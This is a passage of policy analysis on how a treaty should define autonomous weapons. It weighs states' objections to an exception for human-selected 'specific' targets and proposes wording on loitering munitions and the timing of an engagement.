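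Norway argued that negotiators can narrow a broad definition later more easily than they can widen a narrow one. This seems right, because a government that has already bought a weapon will resist a change that brings that weapon under the rules. Drafters should therefore worry more about leaving out an uncontrollable weapon than about including a naval gun.

### Whether "specific" groups of targets reopen a gap

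Paragraph 25 leaves out weapons sent against a specific target or a specific group of targets that people have chosen. This exception could narrow an otherwise broad paragraph. Norway called the June 2026 draft, which contained an earlier version of the exception, a marked step back from the previous text.

Pakistan set out the objection most clearly. It said that officers often define a group of targets by its characteristics. If such a group counts as "specific", a munition sent to attack any matching object over a wide area would fall outside the description, even though weapons of this kind prompted the talks. Pakistan said that "the second sentence undoes the first" and proposed returning to "the specific target or targets", without mentioning groups.

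Before the adoption, the chair stated that the exception does not cover mere categories of target, according to the United Nations transcript. But paragraph 25 does not include this explanation, and governments could support the wider reading by citing the argument, recorded by SIPRI, that a class of targets can be a "specific military objective". Drafters of a treaty should put the chair's explanation in the text.

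The statement did not resolve the separate problem of delay before an attack. Brazil gave the example of a loitering munition that an operator directs at one specific target but that may circle for hours or even days before it attacks. The exception seems to apply to this weapon, although Brazil considered the danger effectively the same as that of an autonomous weapon.

On 31 August the chair tried to meet this concern by requiring people to determine "the moment of engagement" as well as the target. Singapore objected that nobody can specify the exact moment even for ordinary missiles and torpedoes, because targets move. The United Kingdom preferred "circumstances of engagement", according to the United Nations transcript. That wording is more practical, because an officer can know that a column of trucks is on an empty road without knowing exactly when a missile will arrive.

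Cuba wanted to go further and require meaningful human control for the exception to apply, since choosing a target during planning does not guarantee control during the attack. This avoids the circularity in the Parliament's definition, because the definition covers a weapon based on what it can do, and control affects only whether the exception applies. But the scope of a treaty would then depend on the phrase that states have found hardest to agree on.

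Norway would have preferred to deal with long-running weapons in the rules rather than in the definition, which is the better solution in principle. If the exception stays, drafters could limit it to a short, fixed period after the people in charge last confirmed the target and its surroundings. The treaty would then cover a munition still circling the next morning but still exclude a missile that arrives within minutes.
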